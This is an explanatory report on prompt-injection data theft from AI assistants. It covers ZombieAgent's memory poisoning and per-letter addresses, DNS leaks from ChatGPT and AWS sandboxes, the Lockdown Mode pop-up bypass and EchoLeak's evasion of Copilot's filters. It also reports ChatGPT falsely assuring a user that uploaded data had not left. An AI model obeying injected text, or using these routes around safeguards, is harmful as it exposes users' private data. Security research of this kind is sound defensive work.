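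Embrace The Red pointed out two practical problems with spelling by request when describing the method in 2023. Requests can arrive out of order, and software may reuse a saved copy of a page instead of requesting it again, so a repeated letter goes missing. Babo solved both by numbering the addresses, so that the letter "a" has one address for the first position, another for the second, and so on. A name of nine characters then needs 37 × 9, or 333, addresses in the email. The attacker can reorder characters that arrive out of sequence, and ChatGPT never opens the same address twice.

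Rehberger later proposed refusing repeat visits and keeping copies of pages. The numbering also bypasses both fixes, because it gives each "s" in "password" its own address.

Babo reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that handles such reports for OpenAI. Three days later he sent a version that he said worked every time, and Bugcrowd reproduced it the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, Radware did not explain how OpenAI fixed it.

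### Memory first, then email

The attack described so far steals data only once. To keep stealing data, Babo needed a planted memory, but OpenAI had set two rules that made this harder. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat once it had used a connector there, and it would not open an attacker's web addresses stored in a memory.

The first rule stopped malicious emails, which arrive through a connector, from writing to the user's memories. It applied in only one direction, so ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connector afterwards.

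Babo's attack began with a file that could change the user's saved ChatGPT memories if the user uploaded it, because an uploaded file does not count as a connector. The file added two instructions to those memories. The first was to find an email with a certain subject line whenever the user wrote anything, and to follow the instructions in that email. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

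From then on, ChatGPT began each new chat by loading the planted memory, then fetched the attacker's email through the connector, and turned to the user's question only after the theft. The second rule did not prevent this because the memory contained only an instruction to check the mail, and the addresses to open were in the attacker's email. An attacker could presumably send new instructions in another email with the same subject, much as Rehberger's planted memory had made ChatGPT fetch new instructions from a website.

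Strictly blocking the reverse order as well, with no connectors after memory, would have left most people who use memory without connectors, because ChatGPT loads saved memories at the start of a conversation. A narrower rule would require a record of where each memory came from. If the software had recorded that a memory came from a shared file, it could have withheld only that memory, or asked the user about it, before opening the mailbox. Wu and colleagues had proposed labels of this kind for text in a conversation.

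Babo also used the file to alter the medical history that ChatGPT had stored about a user, and ChatGPT then gave harmful advice based on the altered history. The attack sent no data out of the system, so no rule about links would have stopped it.

### Spreading through the victim's contacts

In another version, the email contained instructions for ChatGPT to collect the most recent email addresses in the inbox and send them to the attacker, marking the end of each with a special character. The attacker's server then automatically sent the same malicious email to every address it received.

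This resembles a computer worm, except that ChatGPT only supplies the addresses and the attacker's own server sends the mail. The messages come from a stranger rather than a colleague's account, so mail filters may still stop them. But the attack needs no permission to send mail, so it would spread even through a user who had given ChatGPT read-only access to Gmail.

The attack keeps spreading only while each victim leads, on average, to more than one new victim. With ten contacts harvested per victim, more than one in ten would have to connect ChatGPT to their mailbox, ask about their mail and have ChatGPT follow the attacker's instructions. That was unlikely among the general public in 2025 but less so inside a company that had set up the connector for all its staff, and Radware notes that an attacker could target a particular organisation. Harvesting is also slow. A 24-character email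 address and its end mark take 25 requests, so ten contacts take about 250. Radware demonstrated the technique but gives no figures for how far it spread.

### Only addresses that a crawler has already seen

Unlike the exact-address rule, which concerned what the model did to an address, the rule that OpenAI described on 28 January 2026 depends on how the address came to exist. OpenAI published a technical paper on it at the same time. This is the crawler-based rule that also fixed the link check for pictures.

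The rule lets the agent load a page or picture by itself only if the crawler has already recorded that exact address on the public web. If the crawler has not recorded it, and the agent does not try a different website, the user sees a warning that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The warning shows the address, which the user can copy, open or ignore.

According to OpenAI, by March 2026 the same mechanism covered searches and page loads in Deep Research, where Radware had seen no comparable check in June 2025. It also covered navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Similarly, small applications inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent.

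OpenAI claims the rule guarantees only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data "through the URL itself". The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations, accounts or personal data, so its record would be the same whatever the user's secrets were. An address built from a secret during a chat will therefore not be in the record, except by coincidence. This argument does not depend on the model's behaviour, so it holds even if an attacker has completely taken over the model.

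The guarantee covers only data that leaks "quietly", so a user who reads the warning and opens the link anyway can still leak data. ShadowLeak's email would still reach the model, which might still follow the email's instructions, but the software would pause the request that carries the data.

OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites, which could still have let through the forwarding links on bing.com that Tenable (2025) had used. Under the crawler rule, an attacker who adds a stolen postcode to a link on a trusted site gains nothing from the site's name, because the longer link is a different address. OpenAI also feared that a strict list would trigger too many warnings, but the crawler rule has this problem too, to a degree. A page published five minutes ago may not be in the crawler's record, and a private link to a shared document should never be in it. OpenAI's post gives no figures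 for how often users see the warning.

It is unclear when each part took effect. Rehberger dates the stricter link check to around August 2025, but ready-made addresses that the crawler had presumably never seen still worked for Babo in late September. OpenAI may have applied the new rule to pictures first and to the web tool later, perhaps with the December fix. That would fit Babo's finding that pictures were the easier route to block.

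### What an attacker can still send

The model's choice among the addresses in the crawler's record can depend on the user's secrets, even though the record itself does not. The limit of *k* log₂ *N* bits still applies, where *N* is now the number of recorded addresses whose visits the attacker can observe. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's technical paper points out the trick of using one address per letter.

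The attack now takes more work. In 2025 Babo could invent a few hundred web addresses and put them in an email the same day. Now an attacker has to publish the pages and wait for the crawler to find them, or use a website that has been online for years.

Many services send six-digit login codes by email, so a mailbox is a good place to find them. Each code is one of a million possibilities, or about 19.9 bits. The more pages the attacker has in the record, the more digits each page can represent and the fewer requests the attacker needs to steal a code.

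| Attacker's recorded pages | Digits per request | Bits per request | Requests for one code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 6 |
| 100 | 2 | 6.6 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 10.0 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 19.9 | 1 |

To leak one more digit per request, the attacker needs ten times as many pages. The rule is therefore effective against the theft of whole documents but much weaker against short secrets. Two page loads from the same website look like ordinary browsing. An attacker who only wants the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the mailbox contains anything from a certain law firm, needs just two pages and one request.

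OpenAI can also reduce *k*, the number of requests, by capping how many pages of one unfamiliar site the agent may open in a session. This would make long secrets impractical to steal, but would somewhat inconvenience people who want a site read thoroughly. The cap would have to be one page to protect the login code from an attacker with a thousand pages. Rehberger's two repairs would at least force the attacker to number the pages, and so to get 333 of them recorded instead of 37 for a nine-character name.

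The model also has to learn the code from the malicious email and apply it correctly. This is simple with 37 addresses, but with thousands the email would need a long list or a pattern in the addresses the model could follow, and mistakes would become more likely. Nobody appears to have published a measured error rate for a large alphabet, so the figures in the table are upper limits on what an attacker would get in practice.

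Rehberger, who had complained about OpenAI's handling of these leaks since 2023, called the rule a significant improvement. His main remaining worry was that some developers might not know about the safeguard or might not use it in their components. OpenAI had twice shipped an app without its link check.

### Later cases: Claude's links and a shared noticeboard

Anthropic's assistant Claude had a rule that falls between OpenAI's two. Willison (2026), who had been impressed by the design, explains that Claude's page-fetching tool was meant to open only exact addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. Unlike the rule that ZombieAgent defeated, this one did not allow an address just because it appeared in something the model had read.

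In July 2026 Ayush Paul published a way around it. *The Read-Only Lie*, by the blogger dyb, describes a fake coffee shop website that got Claude to spell out the user's name, employer and home town, one letter at a time, in the addresses it opened. The tool evidently also followed links on the pages it fetched. This helped an attacker because a website can offer new links on every page, with no list prepared in advance. OpenAI's rule would have required a crawler to record those pages first.

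Anthropic confirmed the problem and stopped the tool from following links on external pages. The fix removes the attacker's easiest supply of web addresses, but it presumably also makes Claude worse at ordinary research tasks such as following an article to its original source. Claude can still choose which search results to open, so an attacker with enough pages in the search index may be able to extract a few bits of information from Claude too.

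Data can also leave a connected mailbox without any web address. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports a flaw found by the security company Check Point. ChatGPT runs code for different users in separate sandboxes that can't contact each other or the open internet. But all of them could reach one internal service that supplies software packages, and each could attach notes to the service's entries that the others could read. In Check Point's attack, a malicious prompt or shared conversation led the victim's ChatGPT, within a single ordinary reply, to read instructions from these notes, fetch emails from the connected Gmail account and leave them in notes for the attacker's own session to collect.

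The notes were free text, so the attacker did not need an alphabet and could send long messages in several pieces. OpenAI's crawler was not involved because the agent never tried to open a link. OpenAI closed the route by retiring the service that Check Point had identified. Other leaks bypassed the link rules through the display. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a flaw in ChatGPT's HTML preview, since patched, that attackers could exploit even in Lockdown Mode, a more restrictive setting.

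## ChatGPT's code sandbox and Lockdown Mode: blocking outgoing traffic (2026)

The public-address rule limits which pages and pictures ChatGPT may load by itself. Since 2023, code in ChatGPT's sandbox has been under a simpler rule that bars it from connecting to the internet at all. In February 2026, OpenAI applied the same idea to much of the rest of the product with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that blocks most outgoing traffic. With a ban, the software doesn't need to tell safe addresses from dangerous ones, but the ban must still cover every way out. Check Point, the security company that also found the leak through the shared package service, reported a way out of the sandbox in March and a way around Lockdown Mode in November. OpenAI had closed both before Check Point published.

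### Why a name lookup can carry data

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates domain names into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach each other on the internet. To look up an address, a program sends a query to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches the name server for that domain. The domain's owner controls that server.

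The domain's owner can therefore see the full name that the program looked up, including anything in front of the main domain. A program can send data to the owner by putting it there and looking up the name, without connecting to the owner's computer. Resolvers store answers for a while and don't pass on repeated lookups, but they pass on a name that contains new data because they have no stored answer for it. The reply comes back along the same path and can carry data too.

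Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that ordinary attempts to connect from the sandbox to an outside server failed, as OpenAI intended, but lookups still worked. In the terms of Wu and colleagues, the constraint on transfers from the sandbox to the internet existed and held for connections, but did not cover lookups. A tester who only tried to open a web page from the sandbox would have concluded that all outgoing traffic was blocked.

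A lookup can also carry far more data than a ZombieAgent request, which used a ready-made address to send one character. A domain name can have up to 253 characters, made up of letters, digits and hyphens, with no distinction between capitals and lowercase. If the attacker's own domain and the dots take up about 50 characters, one lookup can carry about 200. A 2,000-character email therefore fits into about ten lookups, if the attacker can do without capitals and punctuation. Code in the sandbox could also generate the names as needed, without a list prepared in advance.

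Check Point says only that DNS lookups were part of the environment's normal operation. One likely reason is that programs find even internal services, such as the one that supplied the sandbox's software packages, by name. A resolver that answered only for those internal names would have met that need without forwarding queries to outside servers.

### From a pasted prompt to the attacker's server

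OpenAI had already restricted the more obvious ways to send data out of ChatGPT. Web search would not send chat content out in a made-up search string. A custom GPT can legitimately send data to an outside service through a feature called Actions, but ChatGPT first shows the user the data and its destination and asks for approval.

Check Point's attack avoided both. It started when the victim pasted a malicious prompt into a chat. Websites and forums offer many prompts that promise better results, and Check Point suggests that an attacker could advertise the malicious prompt as a way to unlock paid features for free. Someone who expects such a trick would not be surprised by a long block of unreadable text in the middle of the prompt.

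From then on, every new message in the chat could leak. The attacker's prompt determined what ChatGPT sent, which could be the user's own words, text from uploaded files, or the model's conclusions. The conclusions may be the most useful to an attacker, because the model has picked out what matters from a long contract or a set of medical results, and a short summary takes fewer lookups to send.

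A custom GPT made the pasting unnecessary, since its maker could put the instructions in its configuration. Check Point built one that posed as a personal doctor. The user described some symptoms and uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name. The GPT gave a medical assessment as expected. The attacker's server received the name and the assessment, although the makers of GPTs officially have no access to users' conversations.

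Training a model to rank its instructions gives little protection here, because the malicious text comes through a channel the model has learned to obey rather than as a tool result. A pasted prompt is part of the user's own message, and a GPT's configuration presumably has a developer's authority, even though the attacker is a third party in both cases.

### Why the model did not resist

The model could still have refused to send private data to an unknown server, no matter who asked. According to Check Point, it assumed that the sandbox could not send data out, so it did not recognise the lookups as an external transfer. It therefore neither refused nor asked for confirmation.

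This is an interpretation, since Check Point could not look inside the model, but the model's answers support it. In the doctor demonstration, the user asked whether the uploaded data had gone anywhere. ChatGPT said that it had not and that the file was only in a secure internal location, although the attacker's server already had the data.

The answer was false, but it matched OpenAI's description of the sandbox. The model has access to the code it writes and the output, but not to network traffic, so it had no way to check. A user who asks the assistant whether data has left the system therefore learns almost nothing. To find out, the user would need a network record, which only OpenAI had.

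The two layers of defence were therefore not independent. The sandbox was supposed to stop a leak if the model failed to. The model might also have stopped a leak through the hole in the sandbox, but it was less likely to do so because it treated the sandbox as sealed. OpenAI could train models to treat any code that handles private data as a possible leak, but most people who upload a spreadsheet want exactly such code, so they would see many pointless warnings.

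Check Point also used replies to lookups to send commands into the sandbox and read the results, a connection known as a remote shell. The model had to start the program that listened for commands but played no part after that. The commands and results did not appear in the chat, and refusal training did not apply to them.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its report on 30 March. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに“見えない情報漏洩経路”、プロンプト1つで会話が外部流出* (2026) adds that nobody had confirmed a real attack using this method. That is only mildly reassuring, because victims would have seen nothing unusual.

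### The same gap at Amazon

Two weeks before Check Point's report, BeyondTrust (2026), another security company, described the same gap in a code interpreter that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents to developers of AI agents. AWS had advertised the service's "Sandbox" mode as completely isolated. BeyondTrust found that this mode still answered DNS queries, and its researchers used those queries to send data out and run commands interactively. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10 and says the service launched in August 2025.

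AWS at first changed its documentation to promise only "limited external network access" and to state that the interpreter could look up domain names, according to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*. An accurate description helps developers decide what data to put in the sandbox, but it doesn't protect data already there. By 22 April, BeyondTrust had updated its report to state that AWS had taken further steps and that data theft through DNS was no longer possible.

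Two large companies had independently built environments that blocked outgoing connections but allowed DNS lookups. Attackers have long used DNS to get data past firewalls, so the mistake probably came from overlooking a familiar service more than from anything peculiar to AI. AI does change who can exploit it, because an attacker on a conventional system must first get a program onto the machine, while a code interpreter will write and run one when prompted.

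### A leak that never reached the internet

Closing the lookups did not fully secure ChatGPT's sandbox. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) points out that in the attack through the shared package service, which Check Point disclosed in September, the attacker did not need a server to receive the data.

A perfect ban on outgoing traffic would not have stopped this theft, because the victim's sandbox and the attacker's were both inside OpenAI's network. Such a ban works only if the attacker is outside, but anyone can get a sandbox by opening a ChatGPT account. The system lacked a constraint on indirect transfers between customers. OpenAI had made a similar mistake in 2023, when a user's GPTs shared one sandbox, although those files all belonged to one person.

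### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for its enterprise, education, healthcare and teachers' plans, and began extending it to personal and small business accounts on 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the mode is intended for a small group of security-conscious users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people do not need it.

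OpenAI says the setting works "deterministically", meaning that it applies fixed rules. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists the restrictions, most of which correspond to a kind of data theft that researchers had demonstrated or could easily imagine.

| Capability | In Lockdown Mode | Leak that this restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Data in a page's address, or in the choice of pages |
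| Pictures in replies | Limited, with none fetched from the web | Data in a picture's address |
| Deep Research | Off | The ShadowLeak route, from a mailbox to a web server |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites | Off | Data typed into a form |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | The user cannot approve network access | A request that the user approves by mistake |
| File downloads for analysis | Off | Data in a download request |
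| Apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections | Data written where an outsider can read it |

Users can still upload files and generate pictures.

Lockdown Mode restricts browsing but keeps a useful part of it. ChatGPT reads copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Under the public-address rule, an attacker could still learn something from which recorded pages ChatGPT opened. In Lockdown Mode, the attacker's server receives no request, so the attacker learns nothing this way, however many recorded pages they have. However, search results may be outdated or missing.

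Canvas normally asks the user before code connects to the network, but in Lockdown Mode the user cannot give permission. OpenAI evidently decided that people at high risk are better off not being asked, since they might answer wrongly.

Willison (2026), in *5th June 2026*, thought the design looked really good. An attacker needs all three parts of what he calls the "lethal trifecta": private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He considers the third by far the easiest to remove without making the assistant much less useful. He also approved of Lockdown Mode not relying on an AI system to decide what to block, since a clever attack could mislead one.

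Willison also concluded that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not protect robustly against a determined data thief. This is compatible with OpenAI's advice that most people can do without the mode. Few people have secrets that would justify publishing hundreds of web pages and waiting for a crawler, and most would notice the loss of live search every day. But the advice depends on how likely an attack is, and an easy attack that anyone could send to thousands of mailboxes would undermine it.

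### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

Lockdown Mode is meant to stop only the last stage of a data theft. OpenAI states that malicious instructions can still reach the model in a stored web page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong. Lockdown Mode does not change file uploads or the memory feature, both of which Babo's altered medical history needed to make ChatGPT give harmful advice.

Memory also connects protected chats with unprotected ones. A user can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, for example to get live search results. If a malicious file has planted a memory in an earlier, protected chat, ChatGPT may load that memory into the unprotected one, where Lockdown Mode does not limit what can leave the conversation.

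Apps are the largest exception for organisations. On a personal account, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any changes to them where these conflict with its protections. It also disables features such as personal finance and shopping agents. In a workspace that an organisation manages, it does not disable every app automatically. Administrators choose which apps and actions remain, because some essential work depends on them. If they choose badly, the customers for whom OpenAI first designed the setting can have weaker protection than someone on a free account.

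OpenAI ranks the risks for administrators and recommends against using untrusted apps at all, and against making changes through trusted apps when an outsider might see the result. For example, if an assistant is allowed to comment on a shared document that a supplier can also open, a comment can carry confidential data to the supplier without any request to an unknown server. OpenAI rates read-only access to trusted apps as medium risk, in a ranking with no low category, because reading changes nothing that an outsider could see but supplies private data that another component might leak.

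Lockdown Mode does not cover Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Developers can separately give Codex internet access, with a list of permitted domains and request types, and OpenAI labels that option "Elevated Risk". An organisation that turns on Lockdown Mode for its programmers therefore does not restrict the tool they may use to handle most of their code.

OpenAI also warns of "unforeseen combinations of capabilities" and newly discovered techniques. The DNS leak is an example of such a technique. OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode a week before it finished closing the leak, and ChatGPT can still analyse uploaded files in that mode. If DNS lookups still worked during that week, disabling the listed features would not obviously have stopped them.

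### A pop-up window outside the sandbox

The bypass Check Point disclosed on 5 November came from a feature that displays a working preview of a web page's code. According to Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, ChatGPT gained this feature in February 2026, the month OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode. The code might come from a stranger, through a malicious prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat, so OpenAI placed the preview inside two nested frames. A frame is a window within a web page, and a browser can restrict what runs in it.

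Most of these restrictions held. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the previewed page could not directly read ChatGPT's stored data or the cookies that keep a user logged in. When the page tried to contact an outside server, the software prompted the user for approval.

New windows were the exception, because the frames were allowed to open pop-ups that ran without the frames' restrictions. To compensate, OpenAI had replaced the page's command for opening a window with a version that asked the user first. Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point found that the page could create another frame inside itself with its own, unmodified command. A pop-up opened from that frame was not restricted by the sandbox or Lockdown Mode.

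OpenAI had used two fixed rules, one stronger than the other. When a frame lacks a permission, the browser denies it to everything inside that frame, including any further frames the page creates. The replaced command applied only to the page where OpenAI had replaced it, and the attacker's code could create another page.

Check Point demonstrated four uses of the flaw, which asked quite different things of the victim.

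| Attack | What the victim had to do |
|---|---|
| Theft of the chat in the desktop app ChatGPT Classic | Chat with a malicious GPT, with no click |
| Malware presented as a ChatGPT update | In the desktop app, click a download link. In a browser, the download could start by itself |
| Theft of a password | Log in on a false page after the attack had signed the user out |
| Other deception in a pop-up | Believe the content |

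Only the first was zero-click, and it depended on a quirk of the app. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* explains that ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop program for Windows and macOS, has a built-in browser that opened windows without any user action. Ordinary browsers usually block such pop-ups. The theft therefore did not work silently against every Lockdown Mode user, contrary to what some headlines suggested. The victim also had to choose to talk to the attacker's GPT, though it need not have looked suspicious.

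The fake update pop-up would have been convincing because it kept ChatGPT's icon and the attacker could set its title. A victim who opened a shared chat in a browser did not need an account. Lockdown Mode was irrelevant to this attack because the attack brought something harmful in and did not have to send anything out.

On 18 September OpenAI removed both permissions from the outer frame. Check Point tried its technique again, and it no longer worked. Duggan found no report of a real attack. The flaw can't be older than the preview feature, so it existed for about seven months at most. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people had Lockdown Mode on during that time. OpenAI will retire ChatGPT Classic on 30 January 2027, according to Clubic.

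The preview had a second flaw. The Hacker News reports that in late October Parameter Labs described how a shared chat could run code with the victim's ChatGPT login after at most one click on the preview. This code acted inside ChatGPT as the victim and could take over the account, whereas Check Point's pop-up escaped the sandbox into a new window.

### A bug and an unreliable model

These cases are some evidence against the view that fixed rules are the dependable part of a deployed system. OpenAI had promised a sandbox without internet access and a setting with deterministic protections, but both let data out. Until it is patched, a faulty fixed rule can even do more harm than a fallible model. An injection that the model usually resists hijacks only a few of the assistants that read it, whereas a software flaw is present in all of them, and the attacker needs only a prompt that reliably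 gets the model to use it.

The same regularity makes a bug easier to remove. Check Point could trace the pop-up to two permissions, and OpenAI could delete them. One retest was then good evidence that the technique no longer worked, because the browser applies a permission the same way every time. Passing a test does not give the same assurance about a model, and a company cannot identify the part of the model that causes any remaining failures. OpenAI could give the date the pop-up flaw was fixed, but it doubts that prompt injection will ever be eliminated.

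However, a successful retest covers only one route and gives little indication of how many others remain. Check Point found three in different parts of ChatGPT within a year, and OpenAI had also been looking for them. New features keep adding routes. The preview pane, released in the same month as Lockdown Mode, was meant to display web pages but turned out to be another way to send data out.

Removing a capability stops more variants of an attack than blocking one way to use it. When OpenAI replaced a command to block one way of opening a window, a small change to the page got around it. Removing the preview's permission to open pop-ups blocked all of them, including those that nobody had thought of. In the sandbox, a filter for suspicious domain names would have left attackers free to try less suspicious ones, while a resolver that refuses all outside names blocks those too. This kind of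 repair works only when the product doesn't need the capability. A preview doesn't need pop-ups, but an assistant that can't read strangers' text would be of little use, so nobody can repair prompt injection this way.

Duggan and Clubic both conclude that the model was not at fault in the pop-up case. They are right about the vulnerability itself, but the theft also depended on the model, since the attacker's instructions presumably had to get it to put the user's messages into a page for the preview to display. Better training might have made that step less reliable for the attacker, as it might have with the lookups, but OpenAI would still have had to remove the permissions.

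Check Point argues that companies should not assume AI tools are secure by default and need an independent security layer on top of the vendor's protections. It sells such products, and its advice suits the pop-up attack better than the DNS attack. The pop-up ran on the victim's own computer, so an employer who filtered outgoing traffic might have caught the stolen messages. The DNS lookups left from OpenAI's servers, as ShadowLeak's requests had, so a customer's security product would not have detected them. It could only have blocked the upload of the confidential file.

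## Microsoft 365 Copilot: three attack chains against layered filters (2025–2026)

Most of the cases so far concern ChatGPT, so the failures might reflect one company's habits. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software, is a good comparison because Microsoft designed the software around the model. The model itself was OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Ravia (2025) in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. Microsoft had several layers of defence in place by January 2025, when Ravia's team at the security company Aim Security got past all of them with a single email, in an attack they named EchoLeak.

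In 2026 another security company, Varonis, published two more attack chains against Microsoft assistants. SearchLeak worked on the business product, while Reprompt worked only on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, which has different safeguards.

### What Copilot reads and what guards it

When an employee asks Copilot a question, software first searches the organisation's data for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. The search covers the employee's mailbox and calendar, files in OneDrive and SharePoint, and Teams chats. Copilot can read anything the employee has permission to open, which in many companies is a large amount of data.

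Outsiders cannot log in to Copilot, but they can email people who do. In the 2023 attack by Wu and colleagues, the victim had to ask ChatGPT to open the attacker's page. Copilot's search, however, can retrieve a stranger's email along with a confidential plan without the employee choosing either.

Microsoft had a constraint on each transfer that an attacker would need. The XPIA classifier checked content passing from the mailbox to the model for injected instructions. XPIA stands for "cross-prompt injection attack", Microsoft's term for indirect prompt injection. Other software removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers before they were displayed. A *content security policy*, which tells the browser which servers a website's pages may contact, restricted transfers from the display to the internet. If the model writes a picture link to any other server, the browser refuses to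 load the picture. The classifier judges wording and can misjudge it, while the other two layers apply fixed rules.

Links were already a known risk in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack, found in February 2024, in which an email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a clickable link, using characters the user could not see. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

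### Getting Copilot to pick up the email

An attacker's email has no effect until Copilot retrieves it, and the attacker does not know what the employee will ask. Ravia's team called its work on this problem "RAG spraying".

Many retrieval systems convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that passages about similar subjects have similar lists. They then fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. They split a long email into chunks, each with its own embedding, so it can turn up for many more questions than a short email, which has one embedding and turns up only for questions near its subject.

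The researchers considered scattering the chunks across the embedding space by swapping or adding random characters. A language model can still read the altered text, but the text's embedding changes. Using an OpenAI embedding model, they measured the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy, where identical texts score 1. The score fell as low as 0.7, which is lower than the score between the phrases "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science".

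They could not tune this for Copilot because they did not know which embedding model it used, or whether it worked this way at all. Instead, they took a simpler approach and wrote the email as a series of office guides, on subjects such as onboarding new staff and taking leave, repeating the same instructions under every heading. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia does not say how often.

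### How EchoLeak passed each layer

**The classifier** was meant to catch instructions aimed at an AI, on the assumption that they differ from ordinary business mail. The researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot, so the email looked like a normal request between colleagues. The model still followed the instructions because it does not reliably distinguish a request to its user from a request to itself. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, which makes such a classifier hard to train.

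The instructions told the reader to take the most sensitive information available and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attack needed a link or an image to carry the data out.

**Link removal** was supposed to ensure that Copilot's answers contained clickable links only to internal pages. Microsoft's filter recognised the usual Markdown link, in which the address directly follows the link's text. But Markdown also allows a label after the text, with the address on a separate line further down, as in a footnote. The filter missed this form and several variations of it, while Microsoft's display software turned them all into working links, so an attacker could use any of them to link to an external page.

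The researchers could now steal data, but the attack still needed one click. To remove the click, they used an image, which the browser would try to load as soon as the answer appeared. Markdown images can also have their address on a separate line, and the filter missed those too.

**The content security policy** then blocked the request because the attacker's server was not on its list of permitted servers. The list Ravia published has 29 distinct entries, 11 of which each cover every subdomain of a Microsoft domain. The policy works only if data sent to a permitted server stays there. Ravia explains that a forwarding link, the kind that got data past ChatGPT's link check, would not work here because the browser would not follow it to load an image. The researchers needed a permitted server that would itself contact the attacker's.

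They found one in SharePoint, which could fetch content from an outside address for display on a page. It worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a preview service in Teams that fetched any address it received, without requiring an invitation. In the final attack, the picture's address pointed to Teams and contained the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data. The browser contacted Teams, which the content security policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker. The policy governs the browser, so it could not block the request from Microsoft's server.

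Copilot also normally shows which documents an answer draws on, which might have led the victim to the strange email. The email therefore stated that, for compliance reasons, the reader should never refer to it. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak* that the victim would at most have seen what looked like a broken image.

### What the layers were worth

Copilot had all the constraints, in Wu and colleagues' sense, that EchoLeak needed to pass, whereas ChatGPT lacked several in 2023. Each constraint failed on a case its designers had not covered. The layers did make the attackers work harder, since each required a new trick and the first picture attack failed outright.

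Once the tricks were known, an attacker could get past both fixed rules, the link filter and the browser's list, every time, because a fixed rule either blocks a route completely or has no effect on it. The attack success rate was then *r* × *c* × *m*, where *r* is the chance that Copilot retrieves the email, *c* the chance that the classifier then misses it, and *m* the chance that the model then obeys it. Nobody has published these values for Copilot, but the attacker could raise *r* with a longer email and *c* with blander wording.

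Ravia traces the problem to what he calls an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the organisation made the model use data from inside it. He compares this to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged one to fetch files for it. He thinks detecting such violations would be a better defence than looking for injections in general, and Aim built a product to do it.

Ordinary mail also crosses this boundary. When a customer writes to ask when an order will ship, an assistant drafting the reply has to look in internal records. Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside email away from internal data by default and combining the two only when the user asks. EchoLeak would then fail for most questions, but someone who asks Copilot to answer the day's mail would still be exposed. Copilot would also lose useful context the rest of the time.

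Reddy and Gujral also list which defences should stop which steps, but they inferred this from published accounts and did not reproduce the attack. They expect a strict content security policy to stop the automatic theft. Copilot already had a policy that blocked unknown servers, so a strict policy must also account for what the permitted servers do.

### Severity, repair and evidence of use

Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft started fixing the flaw in the spring and finished in May, making the repairs on its own servers so that customers did not have to install anything. Its advisory of 11 June, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes the flaw as fully mitigated and records no exploitation. According to Ravia, customers' administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

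Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both rated it as exploitable without privileges or any action by the user.

Microsoft was fairly well placed to look for victims because stolen data would have gone through its Teams service. If the service kept suitable logs, Microsoft's statement is more informative than the usual absence of complaints. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a product in use, although it had no known victims.

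Sources disagree about how new the attack was. Aim described it as the first zero-click attack on a major AI application that did not depend on specific user behaviour. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are fair, because the technique of stealing data through a link or image was more than two years old, but in most earlier cases the user had to point the assistant at the attacker's page or document.

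### Reprompt: a safeguard that checked the first request

Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack that starts with a link to Microsoft's Copilot website. The link contains a prompt, which Copilot Personal ran as soon as the page loaded. ChatGPT also ran prompts from such links automatically until OpenAI fixed this in July 2025.

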